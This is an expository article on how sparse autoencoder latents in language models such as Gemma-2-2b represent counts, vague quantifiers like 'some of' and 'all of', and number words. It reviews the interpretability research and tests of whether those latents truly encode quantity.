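# How sparse autoencoder latents encode counts and quantities in language models

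## Sparse autoencoders and the ways a number can be encoded

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activations of another network, usually a large language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. A language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder's units, called latents, more often respond to something a person can name, such as the Byzantine Empire, climate change or two-digit numbers between 10 and 20 (Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2026).

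These names often refer to number. Latents respond to number words, numerals, plural nouns, phrases like "some of", and even how far a line of text has run. It is much less clear whether they represent a quantity or only something correlated with one. In an early example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on small open models and had GPT-4 describe what the latents responded to. One description was "the number '5'", with weaker activation on personal names and some nouns. It predicted the latent's activations fairly well (a correlation of 0.57), but it does not show whether the latent tracks the character "5", the value five, or a class of tokens that includes both digits and names.

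### The residual stream and the autoencoder

A language model first splits text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or groups of digits. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Halfway through the network, the vector at the word "dogs" can hold information about both the word and its context, such as that the previous word was "seven".

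A model seems to record far more properties than the vector has dimensions. The leading explanation, surveyed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), is superposition, in which the directions for different properties overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the properties are present at once, and a sparse autoencoder relies on this sparsity to separate the properties.

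Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For a residual-stream vector x, the encoder and the decoder compute

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per latent. Each row yields one number, ReLU sets that number to zero if it is negative, and the result is the latent's activation. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per latent, and each column is a direction in the residual stream. The reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. The b terms are learned offsets. Training lowers the loss

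L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error and ‖z‖₁, the sum of the activations, is a penalty on activity. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Nothing in the loss refers to numbers or to any other concept. If latents for quantity appear, they appear because they help to rebuild the vectors cheaply.

The width of an autoencoder is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active on a token. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 and an L0 of 80 or 160 on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. At the larger width and the lower L0, roughly one latent in 800 is active on a given token. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million latents.

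Three activation functions are common:

- ReLU keeps every positive value and leaves sparsity to the penalty in the loss.
- TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, with zero below it and the unchanged value above it; training penalises the count of active latents itself.

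The choice of activation function affects how well an amount can be read off a latent. The sparsity penalty used with ReLU shrinks all positive activations towards zero, as Gao and colleagues note. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. If a latent's raw value matched the number of items, from 1 to 8, and its threshold were 2.5, its activation would be zero for both one item and two. Under TopK, a latent can drop to zero just because other latents are larger on that token.

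None of these autoencoders reconstructs the vector exactly, either. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The part an autoencoder leaves out can contain information about quantity, so failing to find a quantity latent is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that quantity.

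### Latents and features

The literature uses "feature" for two things. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the model has true features, unknown to the researcher, and that the autoencoder learns "dictionary features" that approximate them. Peng and colleagues use the word for the activation of an autoencoder unit. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that this ambiguity is general in machine learning, where "feature" sometimes means the thing that does the representing and sometimes the thing represented. It is safer to use "latent" for a unit of the autoencoder and "feature" for a property that the language model itself represents. A latent may match a feature wholly, partly or not at all.

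Partial matches seem to be common. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point. Two latents from different runs shared the top tokens "mom", "dad" and "my", so they would look the same at a glance. By the paper's measure, nearly all of one latent's weight went to its counterpart, but this made up only about 55% of the counterpart's weight.

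In feature splitting, a feature that one latent covers in a smaller autoencoder is split between two or more latents in a wider one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B, where one latent was active on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L".

Feature absorption is the more troublesome failure because it is hard to notice. A general latent stays inactive on some cases because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that picked out tokens beginning with S quite well but was inactive on the token "short", where a separate "short" latent was active instead. They trained a linear probe, a linear model that reads a chosen property from activations, to find a direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent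 had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with that direction but about five times its activation, so it added a similar amount along it. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent. Absorption happens because "short" always begins with S, so the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent is active instead of two.

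Numbers form hierarchies of this type, since every "seven" is also a number word. A latent for number words in general could be inactive on "seven" because a "seven" latent already covers it. A plot of the general latent's activation against quantity would then show a gap at seven produced by the autoencoder.

### What "number" can mean

Six different things go by the name of number, and a latent may follow one of them and ignore the rest.

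Numerosity is the number of items in a collection. The list "apple, pear, plum" has a numerosity of three, although it contains no numeral or number word. A numeral has a value, which can stay the same when the notation changes, as with 570 and 5.7 × 10². But digits do not always stand for a value. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives the examples of 101 and 911, which can be numbers or strings depending on context. A number word such as "three" is a vocabulary item with its own usage patterns and idioms. An ordinal such as "third" gives a place in a sequence, so "the third runner" refers to one runner.

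Grammatical number is the contrast between singular and plural, and it is only loosely related to quantity. English uses the same plural in "zero dogs" and "two million dogs", and "scissors" takes a plural verb even when it refers to one tool. Finally, vague quantifiers such as "some of", "most of" and "all of" usually give a proportion rather than an amount, so "some of" a crowd can be far more people than "all of" a family.

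Language models appear to separate at least some of these uses. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), succession ("The number after two is three"), arithmetic and other tasks, and compared the vectors at the number token. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, the main directions of variation for one task typically explained less than 20% of the variance in another. For most pairs of tasks, a linear map could still convert the vectors for one task into those for the other, with correlations mostly between 0.80 and 0.90. The numbers therefore kept much the same arrangement across tasks but lay along different directions, so a latent that finds one of these directions could easily miss the others.

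### Four codes for the same eight quantities

Suppose a model represents a quantity from 1 to 8 and an autoencoder has latents for it. The invented activations below show four ways those latents could encode the value. Only three of the local code's eight latents appear.

| Code | Latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | for 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
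| Local | for 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local | for 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Strength | single latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Compositional | P | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Compositional | Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Tiling | centred on 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiling | centred on 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tiling | centred on 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

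Each row is a tuning curve written out in figures, that is, a latent's average activation set against the quantity.

A local code has one latent for each value. It identifies every quantity exactly, but its activations do not show that 4 is closer to 5 than to 8, and a range up to a thousand would take a thousand latents. A strength code needs only one latent, whose activation rises with the value and so preserves order. However, anything else that raises the activation, such as emphasis or repetition, looks like a larger number.

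A compositional code represents a value by which latents are active together and in what proportion. In the table, the quantity is n = 1 + 7q/(p + q), where p and q are the activations of latents P and Q. Activations of 4 and 3 give n = 4, and so do 8 and 6, so the overall strength can vary with context without changing the value. A list of the active latents is not enough to read this code. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) defines an activation's signature as the set of latents active on it, and in the table every value from 2 to 7 has the same signature, P and Q. Because P and Q are so often active on the same tokens, a search for co-occurring latents would find them as a cluster.

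In a tiling, each latent is active over a range of values, and neighbouring ranges overlap. The latent centred on 2 has the same activation at 1 and 3, but a neighbour that is active at 3 and not at 1 distinguishes them. An autoencoder could learn this kind of code by placing latents along a feature manifold, a curve or surface on which the model represents a continuous quantity.

These types of code overlap, because a tiling with very narrow tiles is a local code and a tiling with only two broad tiles is hard to tell from a compositional code. Feature splitting may also turn broad tiles into narrow ones in wider autoencoders, so claiming that a model has a local code for number is risky when the evidence comes from only one autoencoder.

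### Five tests of a quantity representation

A latent can have a neat tuning curve without representing quantity. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from information merely being present to an account that predicts results it was not fitted to. For quantities, these criteria amount to five tests, which concern order, format, confounds, intervention and use.

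Order means that the activations follow the amount. Eight latents can separate eight number words without showing any order, just as eight latents could separate eight fruits, which have no numerical order. A strength code or a tiling shows order in its tuning curves. A local code can only show it elsewhere, for instance in the angles between the latents' directions. Hu and colleagues found that the similarity between the models' own vectors for 1 to 9 fell with numerical distance. They also rotated and scaled the layouts of the numbers from different tasks to fit one another. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the number labels.

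To pass the format test, a latent must respond to the word "three", the digit "3" and a list of three things. A latent that responds only to "3" may encode the character rather than the quantity. Models may pass this test only in part, since Hu and colleagues found digits and words in distinct regions with a similar internal layout. Notation also matters. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict the size of a number from the hidden states of Mistral-7B, a small open model. A probe trained on both decimals and scientific notation explained more than 99.8% of the variance. A probe trained only on decimals explained 56% when applied to scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% when applied to decimals.

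Quantity is also confounded with many other properties of text. A list of eight items is usually longer than a list of three, and its last item appears later in the text. Going from 9 to 10 adds a digit as well as increasing the value. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) notes, citing research on human number processing, that round numbers are unusually frequent in language. A latent's activation could therefore vary smoothly with quantity even if the latent tracks token identity, word frequency, text length or position. To rule this out, an experiment has to hold these properties fixed while varying the quantity, or vary them while holding the quantity fixed.

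Research on reasoning latents gives some idea of how often token identity is the real explanation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent, such as "wait", into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the candidates. A language model found counterexamples for the remaining candidates it examined. An analogous check for number is easy to run by putting "seven" in the name of a television channel and seeing whether the supposed quantity latent responds just as strongly.

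All of this concerns what activates a latent. The intervention test concerns its effects. In a causal intervention the researcher changes an internal activation and measures how the model's output changes. One can set a latent to zero (ablation), raise it (steering), or give it the value it had on another text (patching). Cunningham and colleagues patched by adding to the residual stream the difference in activation times the latent's direction:

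x′ = x + Σ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activation of latent j on the present text, z̄ⱼ is its activation on the other text, and dⱼ is its direction. The sum is over the chosen latents. To study how a model encodes number, we could use two texts that are identical except that one mentions three dogs and the other seven.

Showing that an intervention changes the output is not enough, because almost any large push on the residual stream does so. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) sets out requirements from earlier work. An intervention should change one intended factor and leave the rest as intact as possible, and its result should be compared with a directional prediction. The paper also describes a useful control, removing the same number of random directions. For a quantity, the prediction is that more activation in a strength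 code produces larger numbers, or that moving along a tiling shifts the answer by a matching step. For grammatical number, the natural output to test is a verb, so *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how latents change the likelihood of a singular or plural verb.

Steering a latent can change what a model writes without showing that the latent represents a quantity. As Ma and colleagues observe, steering a latent that merely detects "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, but this would prove nothing about reasoning. Similarly, a "seven" latent can make a model write "seven" without any amount being involved. The use test therefore requires the model to draw on the latents when it compares or calculates. If raising the latents for one of two piles changes the answer to "which has more?", or alters a sum by the right amount, a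 link to the number word alone no longer explains the effect. Yetman illustrates the role of use with a map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink at the printing works but does not represent the ink, because none of the traveller's behaviour depends on that information.

Linear probes are the most common evidence for number representations, but they pass neither the intervention test nor the use test. The usual probe, as in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), is trained to predict log₂ of a number from a hidden state. Accurate predictions show that the hidden state contains this information. They can also be evidence about order, about format if the probe transfers from digits to words, and about confounds if the controls are right. Controls are needed because a probe can learn a good deal by itself. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient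 for Neural Training-State Equivalence* cites a case in which accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on a control task. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that probes can also be highly accurate for properties the model does not need.

A language model's activations can contain the answer to a numerical comparison that the model often gets wrong. Yuchi and colleagues gave seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Linear classifiers on the hidden states picked the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases. The models' own answers were right in 50% to 70% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and two of the models nearly always named whichever number came second. Fine-tuning removed most of the errors. Yuchi and colleagues caution that they never altered the representations while the models were answering.

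A poor probe result is also inconclusive. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension, where one raises the value and the other lowers it. No linear probe can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, but a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they seldom occur together.

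## Vague amounts: from "some of" to "all of" in Gemma-2-2b

The main evidence for a compositional code of quantity comes from four latents in Google's Gemma-2-2b that are active on the word "of". Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found them in 2024 while studying whether latents become active independently of one another. Latents mostly do, but two of these four, one for "some of" and one for "all of", are active together on phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of", and their relative strength changes with the phrase.

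Sparsity training discourages such mixtures, because one latent for "many of" would be penalized less than two. Clarke and colleagues cite toy experiments in which autoencoders learned latents for whole combinations instead of their parts, even though every underlying feature was compositional. A mixture that appears despite this penalty may reflect how the language model itself represents amounts, or it may mean that the autoencoder had too few latents to give each phrase its own.

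### Finding latents that are active together

Clarke and colleagues used autoencoders that others had already trained. Those for Gemma-2-2b came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, and had about 16,000 latents each. They took activations in batches of 4,096 tokens and recorded which latents were active on each token. For Gemma, they ignored special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, because latents co-occurred strongly on that marker and this distorted the later steps.

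They then counted, for every pair of latents, the tokens on which both were active. Raw counts are misleading here, since a latent that is active on a large share of all text will co-occur with almost everything. The team therefore converted each count to a Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens the two latents share divided by the number on which at least one of them is active:

J(A, B) = n_AB / (n_A + n_B − n_AB)

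Suppose that in a million tokens latent A is active on 1,000, latent B on 800, and both together on 600. If they were independent, we would expect both to be active on about 0.8 tokens (1,000 × 800 / 1,000,000). Their Jaccard similarity is 600 / (1,000 + 800 − 600) = 0.5. If latent C is active on 100,000 tokens and also shares 600 with A, the similarity of A and C is only 600 / 100,400, or about 0.006.

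With this measure, the method favours groups of latents with similar frequencies and can miss a rare latent that is active only when a common one is. If a latent D is active on 10,000 tokens, including all 1,000 of A's, the similarity of A and D is only 0.1.

The similarities define a graph in which each latent is a node and each pair has an edge weighted by its score. At first, very weak edges connect nearly all the latents. Clarke and colleagues used a binary search to find a threshold at which the largest connected group had at most 200 latents, and removed all edges below it. Most latents end up alone, and the remaining groups are the co-occurrence clusters. Since the limit of 200 is a practical choice and the same threshold applies to the whole layer, a cluster's boundary isn't necessarily a natural one. A somewhat lower threshold could have added a fifth or sixth latent to the "of"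 cluster.

The last step was to plot each cluster. The team searched for texts that activate the cluster's latents and recorded only those latents' activations, so a token in a four-latent cluster became a list of four numbers, such as (6, 0, 5, 3). They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these lists vary most, then plotted each token as a point along two of those directions. They examined the plots for clusters that made sense to a human reader.

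### Four latents on "of"

Cluster 4740 is in layer 12, near the middle of the network, and is active on the token " of", with its leading space. One of its four latents, number 12257, is active in every case. Clarke and colleagues call it the hub and the other three the spokes, because it has strong links to them in the graph. The phrases correspond to combinations of latents as follows.

| Active alongside the hub | Typical phrase |
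|---|---|
| No spoke | "one of" |
| 5004 | "one of" a stated number, as in "one of five members" |
| 15441 | "some of" |
| 12649 | "all of" |
| 5004 and 12649 | "both of", "each of" |
| 15441 and 12649, with 15441 stronger | "many of" |
| 15441 and 12649, with 12649 stronger | "almost all of" |

The hub latent shows that a latent's label can mislead when read in isolation. Clarke and colleagues describe it as strictly a latent for "one of", based on the texts that activate it, but it is also active on "all of". It may be a general latent for picking members out of a group, with "one of" as its clearest case.

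A cluster for the days of the week, in the first layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, has a similar structure, with one spoke for each of the seven days. Within the cluster, the hub marks tokens that lack a leading space, "Monday" as opposed to " Monday", though it looks like a second latent for Tuesday because its strongest activations are on that word. Other hubs in the same layer distinguish the spellings "ise" and "ize", or "German" and "Germans". Each hub's top examples would not reveal these roles.

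In the "of" cluster, "many of" and "almost all of" have the same active latents but differ in the balance between them. If s is the activation of the "some of" latent and a is that of the "all of" latent, the share a / (s + a) is lower for "many of" and higher for "almost all of". (The formula restates the finding; Clarke and colleagues plotted the average activations for each group of phrases.) The cluster therefore differs from a set of on-off switches, which could not distinguish the two phrases. By contrast, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, which also searches for related latents by statistical correlation, reports features that look like nearly Boolean combinations of earlier ones, where presence and absence carry most of the information.

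The result therefore partly passes the order test. The balance shifts in the direction expected from the labels "some of" and "all of", and the intermediate phrases fall between the two ends. But the evidence only orders a few verbal categories, without a numerical scale, so it doesn't show whether the step from "many of" to "most of" is as large as the step from "most of" to "almost all of".

The amounts seem to be ordered by proportion rather than by absolute size. Gemma-2-2b processes text from left to right, so at the token " of" in "most of the state's power grid" it has not yet reached the grid. The vector there can contain a proportion, which the word "most" supplies, but it can contain an absolute amount only if earlier text has given one. The table also suggests an ordering by proportion, because "both of" and "each of the four datasets" activate the same pair of spokes even though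 one involves two things and the other four.

Latent 5004 is also harder to interpret because the model reads left to right. In "one of five members", "five" comes after the token on which the latent is active, so the latent cannot be detecting it. At most, the latent indicates that a number is likely to follow, or that earlier text has already fixed the size of the group. The second possibility would explain why 5004 is active on "both of", which implies a group of two. Clarke and colleagues found "one of" and "one of n" the hardest categories to separate, and suggest that their labels missed totals mentioned far from the token.

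### Layer 18 and a sparser autoencoder

A finding from one autoencoder at one layer could be an accident of training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 latents and were trained on a feedforward network in Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across the different runs. Those autoencoders were much wider than the Gemma one and trained on a different part of the network, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Gemma. Still, it means the four latents may not all reappear if someone retrains the Gemma autoencoder.

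Clarke and colleagues did no such retraining, but they did find two similar clusters. One is in layer 18 of the same model and has similar categories. In a later comment on *Broken Latents*, a post about how autoencoders mix up features that occur together, Clarke described the layer 18 cluster as a worse example of compositional encoding, with a graph slightly less like a hub with spokes. The graded mixing therefore seems to weaken through the network, though the categories persist.

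The other related cluster is harder to reconcile with the compositional reading. The standard Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 12 has an L0 of about 80, but Gemma Scope also includes a sparser one of the same width for that layer, with an L0 of 22. In the sparser autoencoder, Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster of five latents with much more distinct categories, which they take as a sign of less compositional encoding.

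Nothing about Gemma changed between these two measurements. The model and the layer were the same, and only the autoencoder differed. How compositional the code looks therefore depends at least partly on how many latents the autoencoder can afford to activate. When the budget is 22 for everything in the vector, including topic, syntax and position, spending three on a vague amount is expensive, and one latent per category becomes more attractive. (Co-occurrence also falls as autoencoders grow wider.)

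The gradation may still be real rather than an artefact, because the sparser autoencoder reconstructs the vectors less fully and may leave out the fine differences between "many of" and "most of". One comparison at one layer is not enough to rule out either explanation. One could test them by fitting a linear probe for the graded proportion to the model's own vectors, then to each reconstruction, to see where the gradation disappears.

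*Broken Latents* gives a reason to take the artefact seriously. In one experiment, it trained an autoencoder with only five latents on artificial vectors built from 20 features, each with a fixed strength whenever it was present. Feature 12 was always present when feature 5 or feature 7 was. The latents for features 5 and 7 each absorbed a portion of feature 12 and a negative portion of the other latent's feature. Their activations then had four separate peaks, although each feature in the data was either present or absent. Levels of activation in a latent therefore need not correspond to levels of anything in the model. The experiment used an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share their weights, unlike those in Gemma Scope, so it shows only that the artefact is possible.

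### Proportion or phrase

Clarke and colleagues describe their search for clusters as qualitative and non-exhaustive. For Gemma, they looked through the maps of clusters with five to seven latents and picked out interpretable ones. They seem to have applied this range loosely, because the post describes only four latents in cluster 4740, and a link that Clarke later shared also gives its size as four. A search like this can show that a pattern exists, but not how often an equally neat pattern would appear by chance among a large number of clusters. Clarke and colleagues also say that the Gemma clusters were generally less interpretable than those in GPT-2 Small.

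The map is also less impressive than it looks. Its points are the activations of the cluster's own latents, so a region where the "all of" latent dominates is bound to appear, as are tidy patches when each point is coloured by its most active latent. The map also leaves out the rest of the vector. With an L0 of about 80, dozens of other latents are active on a typical token. Clarke and colleagues report that the most active latents on these tokens are less likely to belong to the cluster in Gemma than in GPT-2 Small.

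The team wrote rules that sorted the contexts into groups such as "some of", "most of" and "all of", and these groups match the mixtures of latents. This match is independent evidence because the labels come from the words, not from the activations, so the two could have disagreed. But the rules sort contexts largely by the word before "of". We would therefore see the same match if the latents encoded that word, or a rough class of such words, and had no connection with amount.

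The gradual shift from one latent to the other does not settle this, because a linear encoder would produce it for many kinds of intermediate case. Suppose that the model's vector for "many of" lies a fraction t of the way from its vector for "some of" to its vector for "all of":

x = (1 − t) x_some + t x_all

Before the threshold is applied, a latent's value on x is the same weighted average of its values at the two ends. If the "some of" latent has raw values of 10 and 0 at the ends and the "all of" latent has 0 and 10, then t = 0.3 gives 7 and 3. This result doesn't depend on what t stands for. It could be a proportion or a similarity in usage, since "many of" and "some of" occur in much the same sentences.

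The same layer of Gemma also contains a cluster that shows this behaviour but does not involve quantity. Cluster 4334 is active on the apostrophe or the "s" of a possessive, and its latents distinguish specific people ("Fisher's exact test"), generic people ("the sellers' promise") and things. Between specific and generic people, one latent declines roughly linearly while the other rises. Clarke and colleagues interpret this as ambiguity about who the possessor is, but they interpret the similar pattern on "of" as composition.

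Clarke suggested in his comment that the graphs might distinguish composition from ambiguity. Compositional clusters seemed to have a hub and spokes, while in ambiguous clusters nearly every latent was linked to every other. He also gave a counterexample, a cluster for positions in a web address that looks compositional but has no hub. Even a reliable rule for identifying composition would not show that a hub encodes an amount, since days of the week can also form a hub and spokes, and nobody interprets that hub as an amount.

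Clarke and colleagues worked with naturally occurring text, in which the phrase and the proportion vary together. Separating their effects would require two sets of texts. One would keep the proportion roughly constant and change the wording, using "most of", "the majority of" and "the bulk of". The other would keep the wording and change the proportion, for instance by stating that 11 of 20 students passed, or 19 of 20, before continuing with "most of the students". If the balance between latents 15441 and 12649 changed with the number of students who passed in the second set, the preceding word could not fully explain it.

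The evidence on format is even thinner. Every activation in the cluster is on the token " of". "Most people" and "60%" express similar proportions without that token, and the post doesn't connect them to these latents. The cluster could be how a more general representation of proportion appears at " of", or it could equally be part of how Gemma handles one English construction. Handling that construction would help predict the next words, since "one of" tends to precede a plural noun phrase, while "all of" is often followed by "them" or "these".

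### Adding up the effects of latents

Clarke and colleagues made no causal intervention on this cluster or any other, and they leave the relation between co-occurrence and causal effects to future work. They mention an earlier study by Parsons and colleagues that examined whether steering with two related latents has different effects from steering with a random pair. The evidence on the "of" cluster is therefore limited to what activates its latents and doesn't cover their effects on the model.

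One part of the missing experiment is whether we could predict the joint effect of the "some of" and "all of" latents on the model's output by adding their separate effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) examined this question in other models. In that paper, latents compose well when their joint effect is close to the sum of their separate effects, whereas Clarke and colleagues call a code compositional when the mixture itself carries the meaning.

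For each prompt, Ma, Mei and Sala took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token, and kept or removed them in random subsets. With a subset S in place, the vector was

h(S) = h₀ + Σ zᵢdᵢ

where the sum adds up the latents in S, each direction dᵢ multiplied by its activation zᵢ. The term h₀ is everything else in the vector, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it stayed fixed. The model then continued from h(S), and the researchers recorded one number from its output, such as how strongly it preferred the correct verb form to the incorrect one.

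They tried to predict this number in two ways. The first-order prediction adds up a fixed contribution from each latent. The pairwise prediction also adds a term for each pair of latents present together. Suppose an output score is 0 with neither of two latents, 2 with only the first and 3 with only the second. The first-order prediction for both together is 5. If the measured score is 9, the pair has an interaction of 4, which only the pairwise prediction can include. The researchers fitted both predictions on 256 subsets per prompt and tested them on another 128.

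Late in the network, adding up the effects of removing individual latents predicts the effect of removing them together well. The tests covered Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks, including subject-verb agreement and deciding which of two numbers is greater. At the main layers, this first-order prediction typically left between 1.5% and 8% of the variation unexplained. Adding pairwise terms still improved the ranking of subsets by their effect in all 18 combinations of model and task, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the latents' contributions with random recombinations that spanned the same space and had the same total made the first-order prediction worse for every model and task, which shows that the latents are better units for predicting effects than arbitrary directions.

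Adding works less well earlier in the network. On the number-comparison task in Gemma-3 4B, it left about 20% of the variation unexplained at layer 9, 14% at layer 17 and 2% at layer 22. Layer 17 is about halfway through that model, as layer 12 is in Gemma-2-2b. The random recombinations mostly showed the same trend, so part of it is probably due to there being less computation left after a late layer.

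Steering was far less additive. Ma, Mei and Sala took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and switched them on in 1,024 combinations while the model answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Summing the separate effects left 64% of the variation in overall accuracy unexplained. Adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%, but in five subjects, including law and physics, those terms made predictions on new combinations worse by the same measure.

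None of these experiments involved Gemma-2-2b, vague amounts or latents chosen because they co-occur. They suggest that testing the "some of" and "all of" latents one at a time might give a fair estimate of the effect of removing both, but would poorly predict the effect of steering with both. The results don't support one reading of the "of" cluster over the other, because two latents that merely promote different words could have perfectly additive effects.

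Under a strict ratio code, the proportion depends only on a / (s + a), so halving both activations should leave it unchanged, while shifting activation from the "some of" latent to the "all of" latent should raise it. Under additivity, each latent contributes an effect in proportion to its activation, so halving both activations should halve the latents' joint effect. Intervening on latents 15441 and 12649 could distinguish the two hypotheses, with random directions of the same size as a control.

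To pass the use test as well, such an experiment would need an output that depends on the proportion. One could give the model the sentence "Most of the 40 seats were taken", change the two latents at "of", and ask how many seats were empty. The larger the shift towards "all of", the lower the answer should be. If the latents only affect wording, the model might become more likely to write "all" in its reply but still give the same number of empty seats.

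## Number words, ordinals and positions in a web address

In the same search for latents that are active together, Clarke and colleagues also found clusters that encode other quantities in different ways. Gemma-2-2b has two latents whose strength follows the size of a number word, and a group of latents for ordinals that begins as a local code and then changes to one based on relative strengths. GPT-2 Small has latents that each cover a different stretch of a web address.

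These clusters don't show how common each code is, because the search misses purely local codes. A latent active only on "two" and another active only on "three" would never share a token, so they would never form a cluster. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found a similar selection effect among the individual neurons of 17 language models. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with a number, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily. With a criterion that allowed for curves, they also found, in every model, neurons whose activity peaks at some middle value.

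### Two latents that follow "two" to "ten"

Cluster 1370 is in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b. The Gemma Scope autoencoders are applied to the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026), so this one works on the output of the first layer. The cluster is active on the words from "two" to "ten", but not on "one" or on digits such as "2". Latents 8129 and 6449 separate the words, and their activations follow the size of the number. Clarke and colleagues found no cluster in the layer that separates these words more cleanly.

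Such an order is unlikely to arise by chance. Nine values in random order come out strictly ascending or descending about once in 181,000 tries (2 in 9!), so we would expect fewer than one such case even among 16,000 latents. The cluster therefore does well on the order test if its order is strict. But other properties of these words, above all their frequency, follow nearly the same order as their values.

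The cluster fails the format test because digits do not activate it. A further check is whether the latents' raw values for digits, before the threshold is applied, lie in order. Single-format latents are unsurprising, given that Hu and colleagues found digits and number words in separate regions. But some units work across formats. Wu and colleagues compared neurons' tuning curves for digits and number words from 1 to 40. The two curves correlated at 0.69 for neurons with a peak in Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2b. The correlations were similar in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, at 0.59 to 0.70, but randomly chosen neurons in those models reached 0.30 to 0.51. Wu and colleagues conclude that the peaked neurons respond to more than the token's identity but still depend partly on format.

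### Value or frequency

After one layer, the vector at "seven" still consists largely of the token's fixed input embedding. The two latents therefore receive nine nearly constant vectors and could sort them by any property that differs among the words.

Small numbers are more common than large ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about 6 million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that frequency falls roughly as n^(−0.77). If number words follow the same law, "two" is about 3.5 times as common as "ten". Clarke and colleagues' sample had fewer cases of higher numbers, so they rescaled one of their plots.

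A number's frequency in text affects how models represent it. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) measured how much each number's representation varies in three models, and this variability correlated at 0.83 to 0.85 with the logarithm of the number's frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists related earlier findings, including that models reason more accurately about numbers that were frequent in their training data.

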